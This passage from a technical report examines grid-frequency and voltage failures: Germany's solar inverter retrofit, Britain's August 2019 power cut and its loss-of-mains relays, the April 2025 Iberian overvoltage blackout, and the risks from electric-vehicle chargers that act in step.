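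The Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Systemstabilitätsverordnung* (2012), an ordinance dated 20 July 2012 that took effect six days later, made the retrofit compulsory. It required network operators to carry out the work and plant owners to cooperate. The work ran late because network operators, owners, installers and inverter manufacturers had to coordinate. pv magazine's *Germany retrofits 200000 PV installations to meet 50 Hz requirement* (2014) reported that some 90,000 plants of between 30 and 100 kW should have been ready by May of that year. pv Europe's later article *Fact check no increased blackout risk when sun out* states that every pre-2012 system above 10 kW has now been retrofitted. Network operators financed the work under the ordinance and the renewable energy law, but BMWi gives no total cost.

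Fixing the upper limit drew attention to a larger problem at the lower one. A second study for the ministry found that 27 GW of wind farms, biomass plants, small hydroelectric plants and combined heat and power units would disconnect if frequency fell to 49.5 Hz. In one respect this was worse than the solar rule, because these plants would disconnect when the grid was already short of power. In December 2014 the cabinet adopted an amendment that required the operators of about 21,000 plants to change their settings.

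### Britain, 9 August 2019

At 4.52 p.m. on a Friday in August 2019, lightning struck a high-voltage line north of London. The line's protection cleared the fault in less than a tenth of a second, as it should, and the line was back in service 20 seconds later. Less than 80 seconds after the strike, relays were disconnecting customers across the country.

The times in the table come mainly from the *Technical Report on the events of 9 August 2019* (2019) by National Grid ESO, the company that ran the grid before NESO. Most of the megawatt figures come from Ofgem's *9 August 2019 power outage report* (2020), which drew on later evidence.

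| Seconds after the strike | Event | Generation lost (MW) | Running total (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 | Small generators disconnect after a jump in the voltage wave | 150 | 150 |
| Under 1 | Hornsea 1, an offshore wind farm, cuts its output | 737 | 887 |
| About 1 | Steam turbine at Little Barford, a gas-fired power station, disconnects | 244 | 1,131 |
| About 1 | More small generators disconnect because frequency is falling fast | 350 | 1,481 |
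| 25 | Reserves stop the fall at 49.1 Hz | | |
| Over some 30 seconds | Unexplained changes in generation and demand | 100 | 1,581 |
| 58 | First gas turbine at Little Barford disconnects | 210 | 1,791 |
| After 58 | Small generators disconnect at 49 Hz | 200 | 1,991 |
| 76 | Frequency drops just below 48.8 Hz and load shedding begins | | |
| 85 | Staff shut down the second gas turbine at Little Barford | 187 | 2,178 |
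| 282 | Frequency is back at 50 Hz | | |

Load shedding disconnected 892 MW of demand and 1.15 million customers. Frequency rose back above 48.8 Hz within a fifth of a second, and all of them had power again within 45 minutes.

The two large plants failed for different reasons. At Hornsea, the wind turbines' controllers reacted wrongly to the voltage disturbance and became unstable, and two of the wind farm's three sections shut down. The same instability had appeared ten minutes earlier without any loss of output. Ørsted, the operator, had a software update planned for 13 August and installed it on the 10th instead. At Little Barford, three speed sensors on the steam turbine gave different readings, so the control system shut the turbine down. Ofgem could not establish why the readings differed.

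These first two failures removed 981 MW, slightly less than the 1,000 MW loss for which the operator held reserves. The loss of small generators pushed the total well above that. The first group of small generators to disconnect may also have caused the second to do so. Bell gives the energy stored in spinning machines that afternoon as 210 GW·s. By the frequency formula, a loss of 981 MW would have made frequency fall at 0.117 Hz per second, just below the 0.125 Hz per second at which the older relays disconnect. Adding the first 150 MW of small generators raises the rate to 0.135, just above that threshold. These are national averages, and the rate was higher in some places, so some relays might have acted even without the first group's disconnection.

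The operator knew about the 0.125 limit and had turned down a group of power stations near Saltend, in Yorkshire, to 969 MW to stay below it. That precaution did not allow for the small generators that a fault itself would disconnect. Ofgem calculated that a fault on both circuits of the line serving Saltend would have removed at least 1,600 MW from the grid that day. A similar power cut could therefore have happened even if Hornsea and Little Barford had worked perfectly.

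Relay settings were only part of the cause of the power cut. Reserves that should have acted within ten seconds delivered 17 per cent less than promised, and the gas turbine failed just as frequency was recovering. Ofgem doubts that full delivery would have prevented load shedding. It also estimates that small generators lost 1,300 to 1,500 MW over the whole event, possibly more than the 1,378 MW lost by the large plants. The owners of Hornsea and Little Barford each agreed to pay £4.5 million into a fund for energy consumers. Most small generators do not need a licence, so Ofgem's investigation of licence holders did not cover them.

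Load shedding itself removed more generation. The local networks disconnected 892 MW of demand, but demand on the transmission system fell by only about 350 MW, less than half that amount. The difference suggests that another 550 MW of small generators stopped at the same time. Some of the customers that the relays disconnected were also being paid to provide reserve.

### The trains that would not restart

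The worst disruption was on the railways, and most of it came from trains shutting down automatically rather than from load shedding. The overhead wires still had power, but 29 trains run by Govia Thameslink Railway shut down when frequency fell below 49 Hz. Drivers could restart some, but the other 22 had locked out and needed a technician, and they blocked the lines into St Pancras and King's Cross. Passengers had to leave 30 trains, including some trapped behind the stranded ones. The railway cancelled 371 services and cut short another 220. National Grid ESO's earlier report put the number of trains that shut down at about 60.

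Railway standards give 47 Hz as the lower limit for the power supply, but require trains to run normally only between 49 and 51 Hz. Outside that range a train may reduce its performance or disconnect, and the settings on these trains appear to be based on that allowance. The trains helped the grid very slightly by shutting down, because this reduced demand. The harm came from the lockout, which on some trains lasted for hours after the frequency recovered. The remedy was a software update that lets the trains restart without a technician.

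### How a relay confuses a national disturbance with a local one

Loss-of-mains protection tripped the small generators that disconnected in the first second. Without it, a generator could keep feeding a district that had been cut off from the grid, where live wires could injure repair crews and unsteady voltage could damage equipment. The protection relay usually receives no signal showing whether the district is still connected, so it must rely on the voltage at its own terminals alone.

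When a district breaks away from the grid, its generation rarely matches its demand. With little spinning machinery to slow the change, frequency moves quickly, and some relays detect this. Others detect the jump in the voltage wave, which engineers call vector shift. National Grid ESO uses a jump of more than 6 degrees as the trigger, equal to a third of a millisecond.

Both tests worked while the national grid had enough large generators running. Their inertia meant that frequency almost never changed by 0.125 Hz per second unless a district had separated from the grid. As inertia fell, losing one or two power stations became enough to change frequency that fast. A lightning strike can also shift the voltage wave over a wide area without separating any district. In each case the relay measures correctly and follows its rule, but the reading can now have causes other than a separated district.

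The number of generators following the rule grew at the same time. Small-scale generation in Britain rose from 7 GW in 2009 to more than 37 GW, according to an expert's estimate published by the Science Media Centre after Ofgem's report. Ofgem's figure is lower, at about 25 GW of recorded capacity in 2018. Network companies did not measure most of these generators in real time, so even the official estimates of how much generation disconnected on 9 August are ranges.

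### The programme to change the relays

Before the power cut, Britain had already planned to replace these settings. The Accelerated Loss of Mains Change Programme ran from October 2019 to August 2022 and, according to Electricity North West's *Updating your LoM protection*, helped thousands of generator owners pay for the changes. *An analysis of the August 9th 2019 GB transmission system* (MacIver, 2021) gives the new limit as 1 Hz per second, or 0.5 Hz per second for thermal generators. Owners also had to remove vector-shift protection. The installer Spirit Energy says the new relays wait half a second before disconnecting, several times longer than the fault on 9 August lasted.

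A less sensitive relay may fail to detect that a district has broken away from the grid if the district's generation and demand happen to match, because frequency then drifts slowly. The new setting slightly increases this local danger to make the national grid safer.

The funding has ended, but some of the work may be unfinished. SP Energy Networks' *Accelerated Loss of Mains Change Programme* gives 1 September 2022 as the deadline for generators of 11 kW to 50 MW that were connected before February 2018, and says owners must still declare whether they comply. UK Power Networks' *Loss of Mains protection requirements* allows them 26 weeks from the first notice. Partway through the programme, its *Window 5 Report* described good progress but said a significant number of sites remained.

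Generators may not always comply with code changes. On 9 August, some generators larger than 5 MW reportedly reduced their output, although a 2014 code change should have altered their rate-of-change settings. Others disconnected at 49 Hz, despite an earlier change that lowered the limit for larger units to 47 Hz.

NESO has described the risk from vector-shift relays as "fully mitigated" since the programme. When Bell asked what this meant, NESO's staff explained that they hold enough fast battery reserve to cover the small generators they assume will still disconnect. This is a reasonable precaution, but it does not remove the fault. NESO's *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2025 Supplementary Report* (2026) likewise confirms that its model still adds losses from rate-of-change relays to the initial failure. Bell found significant uncertainty about the number, type and settings of generators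 connected at each point where local networks meet the national one.

### Does a gradual response solve the problem or move it?

A gradual response comes close to solving the problem for Germany's solar plants. Suppose each inverter reduces its output by 40 per cent for every hertz above 50.2. At 50.3 Hz, a 9 GW fleet would cut its output by 0.36 GW, whereas the old rule would already have removed all 9 GW. If frequency stops rising, the reduction stops too. The fleet therefore helps to prevent a blackout, which the old rule could have caused. Clean Energy Wire's *Solar power poses no risk to German grid stability* reports that new inverters across Europe have had to respond this way since 2018, and that this has helped to steady frequency in real events.

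Staggered thresholds are a weaker remedy. Nine groups of 1 GW, each with its own threshold, would disconnect in steps that the 3 GW reserve could cover. But FNN's version assigned thresholds by type of inverter, so the size of a step would depend on how many inverters of that type people had bought. The steps would also grow with the fleet unless someone kept adding thresholds. Bell suggests random delays for car chargers, which spread out a jump in demand in much the same way.

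A gradual response depends on inverters measuring frequency accurately and reacting fast enough. Winter, Schulz and colleagues, in *Lab-based Implementation and Verification of new LFSM requirements*, have been testing a faster version for forthcoming German rules. A gradual response also helps less when frequency falls, because a solar plant already producing all it can has no more power to add. It doesn't change other limits, such as the voltage at which small solar units disconnect, which mattered in Iberia in 2025.

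Britain's relays could not have used this remedy, because a generator cannot partly disconnect from a district that has broken away. The only option was to raise the limit, and NESO has since used much of the added margin to run the grid with less inertia. NESO's *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2025* (2025) explains the new minimum of 102 GW·s. NESO calculated that 90 GW·s would hold the fall in frequency to 0.5 Hz per second after the largest loss it expects in future, 1,800 MW. It then added 12 GW·s to cover the inertia lost with the failed unit. The relay limit therefore still helps determine how much inertia Britain needs, as it did when it was 0.125 Hz per second.

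Even so, the country is better off, because it now takes a much larger loss to start disconnecting small generators, provided someone has changed their relay settings. Ofgem also received information that some inverters have limits programmed by the manufacturer that neither the network company nor the owner knows about. Adjusting a separate relay would not change those limits.

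## The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

On 28 April 2025, power plants in Spain disconnected because voltage was too high, and within 90 seconds all of mainland Spain and Portugal had lost power. The small generators that disconnected in Britain in 2019 did so because of what they measured in the grid's frequency or the timing of its voltage wave. Digital Substation, an engineering website, gives the lost load as 25,638 MW in Spain and 5,900 MW in Portugal, a total about 35 times what load shedding disconnected in Britain. More than 50 million people lost supply, and trains, traffic signals and telecommunications failed across much of the peninsula. France lost only about 7 MW of load, though one of its nuclear plants also shut down.

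A panel of 49 experts, led by engineers from Austria and Hungary, investigated the blackout for ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators. The panel published its 472-page final report on 20 March 2026. The accompanying briefing, ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), describes the blackout as Europe's most severe in over 20 years and the first caused by overvoltage.

### The oscillations before the blackout

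*The 2025 Iberian Blackout* (Bialek, 2026) reports that wind and solar supplied about 70 per cent of Spain's generation at midday, much of it in the south-west. Only ten conventional power stations were controlling voltage, few of them in the south-west. One more should have been running in Andalusia, but it had become unavailable the evening before. *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (Gouverneur, 2025) reports that the Spanish grid operator, Red Eléctrica, used a substitute overnight, then decided after a security assessment that it did not need one for the rest of the day.

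Voltage on the main 400 kV network became more variable from about 9 a.m. and came close to Spain's upper limit of 435 kV shortly after 10.30. At 12.03, power, voltage and frequency began to swing about once every 1.6 seconds, and continued to do so for five minutes. Investigators traced this oscillation to the inverter controls of a plant in southern Spain, which the reports do not name. A slower oscillation, with a swing roughly every five seconds, followed at 12.19. This was a familiar pattern in which generators in Iberia speed up as those in eastern Europe slow down, and then the reverse.

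The oscillations died away after the Spanish and French operators followed their common protocol for damping them. Red Eléctrica reconnected ten transmission lines to strengthen the connections within the grid. It cut exports to France by turning down plants in the south, and it switched the direct-current link with France to a constant flow. Because voltage had dipped during the oscillations, it also disconnected some reactors, which are large coils that lower voltage by absorbing reactive power.

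But nearly all of these steps raised voltage. A line produces reactive power in proportion to the square of its voltage and absorbs it in proportion to the square of its current. If the current falls by a third, absorption falls by more than half while production hardly changes, and the surplus raises voltage. Cutting exports reduced the current on lines across Spain, and reconnecting ten lines spread the remaining current over more of them.

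At 12.32 the oscillations had stopped and voltage was below 420 kV, well within the Spanish limit. Digital Substation reports that the grid had satisfied the N-1 rule in all the operators' calculations that morning.

### The 84 seconds from 12.32

The times and amounts below come from Bialek and from Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, which both draw on the panel's report.

| Time | Event | Power lost (MW) |
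|---|---|---|
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:48 | Large wind and solar plants reduce output but stay connected | 500 |
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:57 | Smaller wind and solar plants disconnect or cut output, for unknown reasons | 208 |
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:57 | Local networks draw more power, partly because rooftop solar disconnects | 317 |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, and several plants with it | 355 |
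| 12:33:16 | Solar plants at two substations near Badajoz disconnect | 727 |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants disconnect in several provinces | 928 |
| 12:33:19 | Iberia starts to fall out of step with the rest of Europe, and load shedding begins | |
| 12:33:20 | The link to Morocco disconnects | |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect | |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France disconnects, and the Iberian grid collapses | |

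The usual figure for the generation lost before the collapse is 2.5 GW, which leaves out the first row. Including it brings the total to about 3 GW, roughly the loss that the connected European grid keeps reserves to cover. A shortage of that size need not have blacked out two countries, but voltage kept rising, so more plants kept disconnecting.

The order of events is less certain than the table suggests. WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026) quotes the panel's caveats that many plant owners said they had no fault recordings, that clocks at different sites did not agree closely enough, and that some disconnections may be missing. Overvoltage protection certainly caused some of the 928 MW loss, but the panel could not establish the cause of most of it.

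### How a disconnection can raise voltage

When a power station disconnects, the usual worry is that frequency will fall. In Spain, it also mattered that the wind and solar plants had been absorbing reactive power. They ran at a fixed power factor, so their reactive power stayed in a constant ratio to the power they delivered, regardless of the voltage.

Suppose a solar farm delivers 100 MW and absorbs 20 megavars of reactive power. If it reduces its output to 50 MW, it absorbs only 10 megavars, and nearby voltage rises. If it disconnects, it absorbs nothing. A plant that controlled voltage would instead absorb more as voltage rose. At this illustrative ratio, the 500 MW reduction in the first row would have removed 100 megavars of absorption before any large plant disconnected.

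Much of the lost power had been travelling from the south-west to the rest of the country. Once it stopped, those lines carried less current and absorbed less reactive power. As the voltage rose, the lines also produced more reactive power. A rise from 400 to 420 kV increases a line's production by about 10 per cent.

High voltage can damage insulation and electronics, so plants have protection that disconnects them when voltage rises too far. Each plant that disconnected raised the voltage for those that remained, and some of them then reached their own limits.

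The voltage rise at the transformer near Granada was local. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* gives the voltage on its 400 kV side as 417.9 kV, which would have been acceptable anywhere in Europe. The protection acted on the 220 kV side, where voltage had risen further. Operators watching the main network would have seen nothing out of range there. Nineteen seconds later, when the first plants near Badajoz disconnected, the reading on the 400 kV network was 435.4 kV, though the panel thought the disconnection might already have affected the reading.

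gruizlegal (2026), in *Informe final sobre el apagón*, reprints a passage from the final report that gives some idea of how unfamiliar this kind of failure was. Voltage in Spain was more than 10 per cent above normal for 16 seconds. The official European scale for grid incidents counts a voltage violation only after 30 seconds, so the overvoltage that brought down the grid did not qualify as one.

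### Load shedding and the separation from France

As generation disappeared, frequency in Spain and Portugal fell, and relays began disconnecting customers in both countries. Power Magazine reports that the relays worked as designed. They could not stop the collapse because the remaining generators were disconnecting over high voltage, and cutting demand tends to raise voltage. Many of the disconnected customers had motors and other equipment that absorbed reactive power, and the lines also absorbed less of it because they carried less current.

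It is hard to say how much harm the load shedding did. EPRI, an American research institute, warns in its *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) that load shedding can speed up a collapse on a grid with weak voltage control. Two Spanish power companies, Iberdrola and Endesa, paid for that review. Bialek agrees that load shedding made the overvoltage worse, but adds that the investigation found the blackout would have happened even without it. Disconnecting power stations also tends to raise voltage, so neither of the usual emergency measures would have worked. The grid needed equipment that could absorb more reactive power within seconds.

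By 12:33:19 the Iberian generators were slowing, while those in the rest of Europe still turned at close to normal speed. When two groups of generators drift out of step, large surges of power flow between them. Protection systems disconnected the alternating-current lines to France in response, which kept the disturbance out of the rest of Europe. The direct-current link kept exporting power from Spain for another two and a half seconds, even though Spain was running short, because operators had set it to a constant flow during the oscillations.

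### The control faults

Renewable plants ran at a fixed power factor because Spanish rules required it. Operating Procedure 7.4 made large conventional generators responsible for adjusting their reactive power to suit the voltage, while wind and solar plants only had to keep to their ratio. Industry associations quoted in Strategic Energy's *ENTSO-E factual report on the Iberian blackout* (2025) say that renewable plants were not legally allowed to control voltage. Their inverters could absorb or supply reactive power on command if they had spare capacity, and Britain and Portugal already use inverters this way. Spain also did too little to limit how fast these plants could change their output, so a quick cut could move voltage as sharply as switching a piece of grid equipment.

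Spain revised the procedure on 12 June 2025, about six weeks after the blackout. According to Bialek, the first renewable plants were authorised to control voltage only in October 2025.

Several large conventional generators also fell short of the procedure's requirement to meet their reactive power target at least 75 per cent of the time. The procedure did not specify how quickly generators had to respond, and they faced no financial penalty for missing the target. EPRI questions whether the targets took proper account of the limits of nuclear units, so the shortfall may be smaller than it looks.

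Reactors might have made up the difference, but staff in Spain switched them by hand. At 12.32 only about 58 per cent of Spain's reactor capacity was connected, partly because operators had disconnected some of it during the oscillations. They had no time to decide which reactors to reconnect and then switch them. In France, about half of such equipment switches automatically. EPRI describes a seven-second fault in Sweden in 2022 during which 35 devices switched automatically and helped prevent a collapse. Spanish operators had made more than a hundred manual switching actions affecting voltage on the morning of 28 April, and EPRI thinks that so many can make it harder for staff to keep track of the state of the grid.

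Spain's voltage limits also left very little room for error. Most of Europe keeps its 400 kV networks between 380 and 420 kV, but a 1998 Spanish procedure allowed up to 435 kV. Generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age, so some were allowed to disconnect once the voltage reached the legal maximum.

Some plants disconnected even earlier. The panel found relays with limits set lower than the rules required, and some that acted instantly instead of waiting for a brief spike to pass. Others measured voltage away from the point where the plant joined the grid. Digital Substation reports that at least ten disconnections broke the applicable requirements. As with Britain's loss-of-mains relays, nobody had checked these settings across the whole fleet.

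Rooftop solar was the hardest part to monitor because neither Red Eléctrica nor the local network companies could measure most systems below 1 MW in real time. When one of these systems disconnects, the house starts drawing power from the grid, which looks like a rise in demand in the control room. Power Magazine reports that data from two inverter manufacturers showed these systems disconnecting as transmission voltage rose. The 317 MW in the table is an estimate of the net effect, which also includes appliances drawing more power at higher voltage.

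### Restoring the two grids

Red Eléctrica restored the Spanish grid by bringing in power from France and Morocco and by starting some power stations without outside supply, a procedure called a black start. It used these stations to form small islands of working grid that it could later join together. According to PowerPeak Digest, eight such islands were running by 15.30. Black starts failed in Galicia, Cantabria, Andalusia and several other areas, which had to wait for power from their neighbours.

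Portugal began restoring power with black starts at two power stations and reconnected to Spain at 18.36. Its transmission grid was fully restored at 00.22 on 29 April, just under 12 hours after the collapse. Spain's was restored at about 04.00, after 15 and a half hours, usually reported as 16. Many customers had power again well before then.

Telephone failures delayed the restart. Red Eléctrica's own voice system kept working, but those of some local network companies and generators failed, so staff could not coordinate. Small solar plants also caused delays. A newly restarted island of the grid has few generators to balance it, so the sudden extra generation when lines with a lot of solar came back could make it collapse again.

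### Were renewables or low inertia to blame?

Many early commentators blamed Spain's dependence on wind and solar. Some tied the blackout to the government's plan to close its nuclear plants, a dispute that was still going on when the final report came out (Euronews, 2026). The more technical version of the argument was that the grid had too little inertia. *Spanish blackout 2025* (Malý, 2025) describes a study by Luis Rouco, an engineering professor at Comillas Pontifical University in Madrid. Rouco estimated that inertia was about 35 per cent below the level ENTSO-E recommends. He also found that only one gas-fired plant was running in southern Spain, when earlier practice would have called for five.

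Red Eléctrica (2025), by contrast, maintained that inertia was above ENTSO-E's recommendation. The panel ran simulations and found that Iberia would have fallen out of step with Europe even with much more inertia. The UK Energy Research Centre's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* quotes the panel's conclusion that the key phenomenon was ineffective voltage control. This makes physical sense, because inertia slows changes in frequency, while a relay that disconnects a plant at 435 kV responds to voltage, not frequency. Bialek cites a later paper by Rouco and two colleagues whose title calls the blackout "overvoltage-driven".

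Rouco's point about gas plants is still consistent with the panel's simulations. A gas plant's generator controls voltage as well as supplying inertia, and the simulations suggest that more reactive power in reserve could have prevented the cascade. EPRI found that the number of voltage-controlling units scheduled that day was the lowest recorded in 2025. More gas plants in the south would probably have helped by controlling voltage, which is not the reason most often given. Wind and solar plants could also have controlled voltage if the rules had allowed it.

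The high share of renewables mattered because it displaced the only plants assigned to control voltage, but this does not show that a grid cannot run safely with so much wind and solar. Portugal had similar conditions, but its renewable plants above 1 MW helped control voltage, and none of its generation disconnected until the surge arrived from Spain. Bialek recalls that around 2010 engineers generally thought wind and solar could not exceed 20 to 25 per cent of a grid's power without serious trouble. The limit in Ireland is now 80 per cent. At the report's launch, Damián Cortinas, who chairs ENTSO-E's board, described voltage control as "something we've been able to do for decades", according to Science Media Centre Spain's *Final blackout report by European operators*.

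The Spanish parties have mostly argued about who failed to control the voltage. Carbon Brief's *What we do and do not know about the blackout* reports that a government inquiry in June 2025 blamed both errors at conventional power plants and bad planning by the grid operator, Red Eléctrica. Red Eléctrica said that certain power stations had not controlled voltage as the regulations required. It said its own reactors and capacitors had worked but were no substitute for generators that adjust continuously.

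The large power companies blame Red Eléctrica. Marina Serrano, president of their association Aelec, said in June 2026 that the operator had run the grid with the year's lowest level of synchronous generation, which comes from spinning generators. Bolsamania's *Las grandes eléctricas insisten en culpar a REE del apagón* (2026) also reports her complaint that the operator had ignored repeated warnings about voltage. EPRI lends this some support. It reviewed recordings supplied by Endesa in which Red Eléctrica's staff discussed a shortage of voltage-controlling plants in the south, and cited the market's practice of using the cheapest plants first as an obstacle to starting more.

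The two accounts are compatible. Red Eléctrica scheduled few plants, and several of those it scheduled delivered less than they should have. The panel listed both problems as causes but did not apportion responsibility, which its mandate left to national authorities. Its finding of many interacting causes is a fair description. Automatic reactors, renewable plants in voltage control or a lower voltage limit would each have removed one part of the loop, and any of them might have been enough to prevent the blackout.

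### The search for a cyberattack

A separate Spanish government investigation found no sign of an attack, according to the news article *Spanish blackout report*. Cortinas said in October 2025 that nothing in the panel's findings pointed to one either, The Sun (Malaysia) reported in *Iberian blackout first known caused by excessive voltage*. Investigators cannot account for every disconnection because fault recordings are missing. But even without a hostile command, the known settings and rules are enough to explain how the voltage rose and why it kept rising.

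### What had changed by December 2026

The largest change is that Spanish renewable plants can now control voltage. Bialek reports further rules in 2026 to strengthen voltage control. PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report* counts 23 recommendations from the panel. All of them rely on existing technology. The panel wants automatic switching for reactors, checks on protection settings and an upper voltage limit of 420 kV in Spain. It also wants emergency schemes that respond to fast changes in voltage, and rooftop solar that can stay connected through a brief spike. The recommendations are voluntary, and the panel has no power to follow them up.

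Spain's regulator, the CNMC, opened dozens of cases against Red Eléctrica and the power companies in 2026. On 3 December, El Español's *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón* (2026) reported that the CNMC had decided the amounts of its first proposed fines. These are for minor breaches, for which the maximum fine is €600,000, according to Qué!'s *La CNMC prepara las primeras multas por el apagón* (2026). The "very serious" cases include one against Red Eléctrica's parent company, Redeia, and one against Iberdrola. Qué!'s earlier *Las multas de la CNMC por el gran apagón eléctrico* (2026) said the regulator expected to close about fifty cases in March 2027 and leave Red Eléctrica's until last.

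Preparations for another blackout have moved more slowly. In October 2026, the CNMC warned that Spain had never fully tested its process for restoring the grid (González, 2026, *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures*). It asked Red Eléctrica to monitor more closely the power stations that would have to restart first. The panel had recommended realistic black-start tests every three years. Spain was also due in January 2026 to publish a new plan for responding to electricity crises. It had not done so by 1 October, when the European Commission opened a case against it and gave it two months to reply (RTVE, 2026, *Bruselas abre expediente a España por no actualizar su plan de respuesta*).

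## Electric vehicle chargers and price-following software that act in step

Small electricity users can endanger a grid just as small generators can, if enough of them switch on or off together. A home car charger typically draws 7 kW, more than twice as much as a kettle. Many chargers are set to start in the same cheap half-hour, and most have clocks that the internet keeps accurate to within a second. Software that follows the same price or contains the same mistake can make them act in step without an attacker. British records so far show only small jumps in demand, and larger accidents appear only in scenarios and calculations.

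### Project REV and its six risks

Project REV (Resilient Electric Vehicle Charging) was an 18-month study that began in July 2021. National Grid ESO, which then ran Britain's grid, commissioned it, and the start-up Sygensys led it. National Grid ESO's *NIA Project Close Down Report Document* (2023) describes the method. Experts from network companies, research institutes and universities listed more than 100 ways in which car charging could make the grid less stable. The team checked that each was technically possible, estimated how many cars each would take and tested one smart charger. It then simulated some of the mechanisms on the operator's model of the national grid.

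Sygensys' *Resilient Electrical Vehicle Charging* (REV, 2022), the first of two technical reports, sorts the dangers into six groups and warns that some scenarios are extremes rather than likely outcomes. The team dropped a planned formal analysis of every failure and its effects because charging technology and markets were changing too fast, so REV explains how things could go wrong without giving the odds. Sygensys has a commercial interest in the problem, since it is developing patented technology to make chargers support the grid.

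A *step* is a change in demand within ten seconds. Thousands of chargers can cause one by starting together when a cheap tariff begins, when an aggregator sends a command or when a faulty update reaches them. They can also stop together. The charger that Sygensys tested stopped after losing its supply for a tenth of a second, and someone had to reset it by hand. Other models may behave differently. But if many responded this way, a brief fault on the transmission system could remove a lot of demand at once, and frequency would rise.

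A *ramp* takes a few minutes, and power stations may not be able to change their output fast enough to follow it. Panic charging before a storm could cause one. Worried owners might press "charge now", and an aggregator's software might react to the same forecast within seconds.

*Oscillation* means that chargers switch on and off repeatedly. A few early users have seen this at home, when the aggregator starts the charger, the home's energy controller stops it to avoid overloading the supply, and the aggregator tries again. One house doing this does not affect the grid, but Sygensys thinks competing control systems could also produce swings of gigawatts. It does not estimate how likely that is.

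The fourth danger is *degraded stability*. When voltage drops by 10 per cent, an electric heater uses 19 per cent less power, which relieves the grid. A charger instead draws more current to keep its power constant, which pulls voltage down further. In a deep dip, solar panels and cars that are feeding the grid must disconnect after 2.5 seconds and stay off for at least 20 seconds, while some chargers go on drawing power. When voltage rises, chargers may disconnect at 10 per cent above normal, before small generators do at 14 per cent, and the loss of the chargers' demand raises voltage further. The Iberian cascade followed a similar pattern, though it began with generators.

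Chargers also make emergency demand control less effective. British grid rules assume that lowering voltage by 2 per cent cuts demand by 1.5 per cent, but a charger draws the same power at the lower voltage. This is consistent with the weak effect of NESO's voltage reduction in June 2026. Load shedding also becomes less effective if the districts it disconnects contain cars that are supplying power.

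Chargers could also disrupt efforts to restore power after a blackout. Flat car batteries and cold homes all need power at once, so demand after a long power cut can be more than twice its normal level. In Sygensys' test, smart charging took nearly three minutes to get back online. Chargers that can't reach their server may start at full power, or they may wait and then all start when the connection returns. Either would make it harder for operators to reconnect demand in blocks that a small, newly restarted grid can carry.

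### Testing the 2 per cent calculation

REV's headline figure uses National Grid ESO's 2021 scenarios for the number of electric cars in 2035, which range from 12 to 26 million. It supposes that 2 per cent of them start charging at the same moment, at 7 kW each:

12,000,000 × 0.02 × 7 kW = 1.68 GW

26,000,000 × 0.02 × 7 kW = 3.64 GW

A sudden rise in demand affects frequency in the same way as the loss of a power station. The largest loss that NESO expects to plan for in future is 1.8 GW, so the lower figure of 1.68 GW is just within that limit and the upper figure of 3.64 GW is about twice the limit. On a grid with 102 GW·s of stored energy, the lower figure would make frequency fall at 0.41 Hz per second at first, and the upper figure at 0.89 Hz per second. If nothing responded, load shedding would begin after 2.9 seconds in the first case and 1.3 seconds in the second. The faster fall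 also exceeds the 0.5 Hz per second at which relays on small thermal generators may act, so some generation could disconnect as well.

Sygensys calls the whole range "significantly more severe" than the August 2019 loss. The upper end fits that description, but the lower end is only slightly more than the 1.5 GW that Britain lost in the first second or so that day.

In 2024, Altabev and Haben put the fleet at about 1 million cars. If 2 per cent of those had started charging together, they would have added only 140 MW. Reaching 1.8 GW would have taken about 257,000 cars, or a quarter of the fleet, compared with just over 2 per cent of a fleet of 12 million.

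The 2 per cent assumption is not extreme. By Sygensys' figures, a typical car uses about 2,500 kWh a year, or roughly an hour of charging a day at 7 kW. If drivers spread their charging evenly around the clock, about 4 per cent of cars would be charging at any moment. The share is higher at the evening peak. National Grid ESO's *Resilient Electric Vehicle Charging “REV”* (2022), the second technical report, puts it at about one car in eight if nobody manages the charging. The 2 per cent is about a sixth of that share. However, those cars would all have to switch within a few seconds, which is unusual and requires a common cause.

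One company's software could make many chargers act in step. Altabev and Haben report that Intelligent Octopus Go, a British tariff that schedules its customers' charging, already managed 150,000 car batteries. If all of them charged at 7 kW, they would draw 1.05 GW, as much as a large power station produces. If one in eight charged, they would draw about 130 MW. The tariff normally spreads charging through the night, so a jump towards 1.05 GW would need both a software fault and an unusually large number of cars plugged in with room in their batteries.

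REV's organisers have answered two common objections. The first is that Norway has a high share of electric cars without these problems. National Grid ESO's second report says that Norway built its grid for electric heating, so cars add relatively little, and that it gets over 90 per cent of its power from hydroelectric plants with plenty of inertia. Britain has neither advantage. The other objection is that the first report exaggerated. The organisers reply that some of the problems would become serious if nobody did anything about them for ten years, which is a more modest claim than the headline figure suggests.

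### Jumps at the start of cheap periods

Britain's electricity market trades in half-hours, and demand already jumps at the boundaries between them. On 18 March 2022, National Grid ESO found a jump of at least 253 MW at midnight and another of 404 MW at 00.30. Frequency moved by about 0.1 Hz each time, half the normal operating margin. To manage the second jump, the control room had instructed generators and other providers to adjust their power by 325 MW.

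It would take about 58,000 chargers of 7 kW each to account for the full 404 MW, but National Grid ESO thinks cars caused only part of it. Storage heaters on Economy 7, a much older night tariff, had long made the first half-hour of the day the most expensive to balance. Sygensys found another jump at 00.30 on 2 December 2021, exactly when the cheap period of a popular tariff for car owners began, but cautions that the timing does not prove the cause.

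A winter trial by the charging company GreenFlux provides better evidence that tariffs bunch charging together. The trial recorded demand from groups of chargers with and without a time-of-use tariff, which sets different prices at different hours. With the tariff, demand rose in a rapid step.

By Bell's account the jumps were still a minor problem in 2026, and NESO had not linked that year's unexplained frequency swings to chargers.

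Operators can prepare for the jump in demand when a cheap tariff period starts, because they know the time in advance. They do the same for half-time in televised football matches, which can raise demand by 1 GW within minutes. Preparing costs more as the number of cars grows. A faulty update or a failed server would probably affect fewer cars than a national tariff change, but it could be more dangerous because it would come without warning and operators would have no reserves ready for it.

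### When prices and demand chase each other

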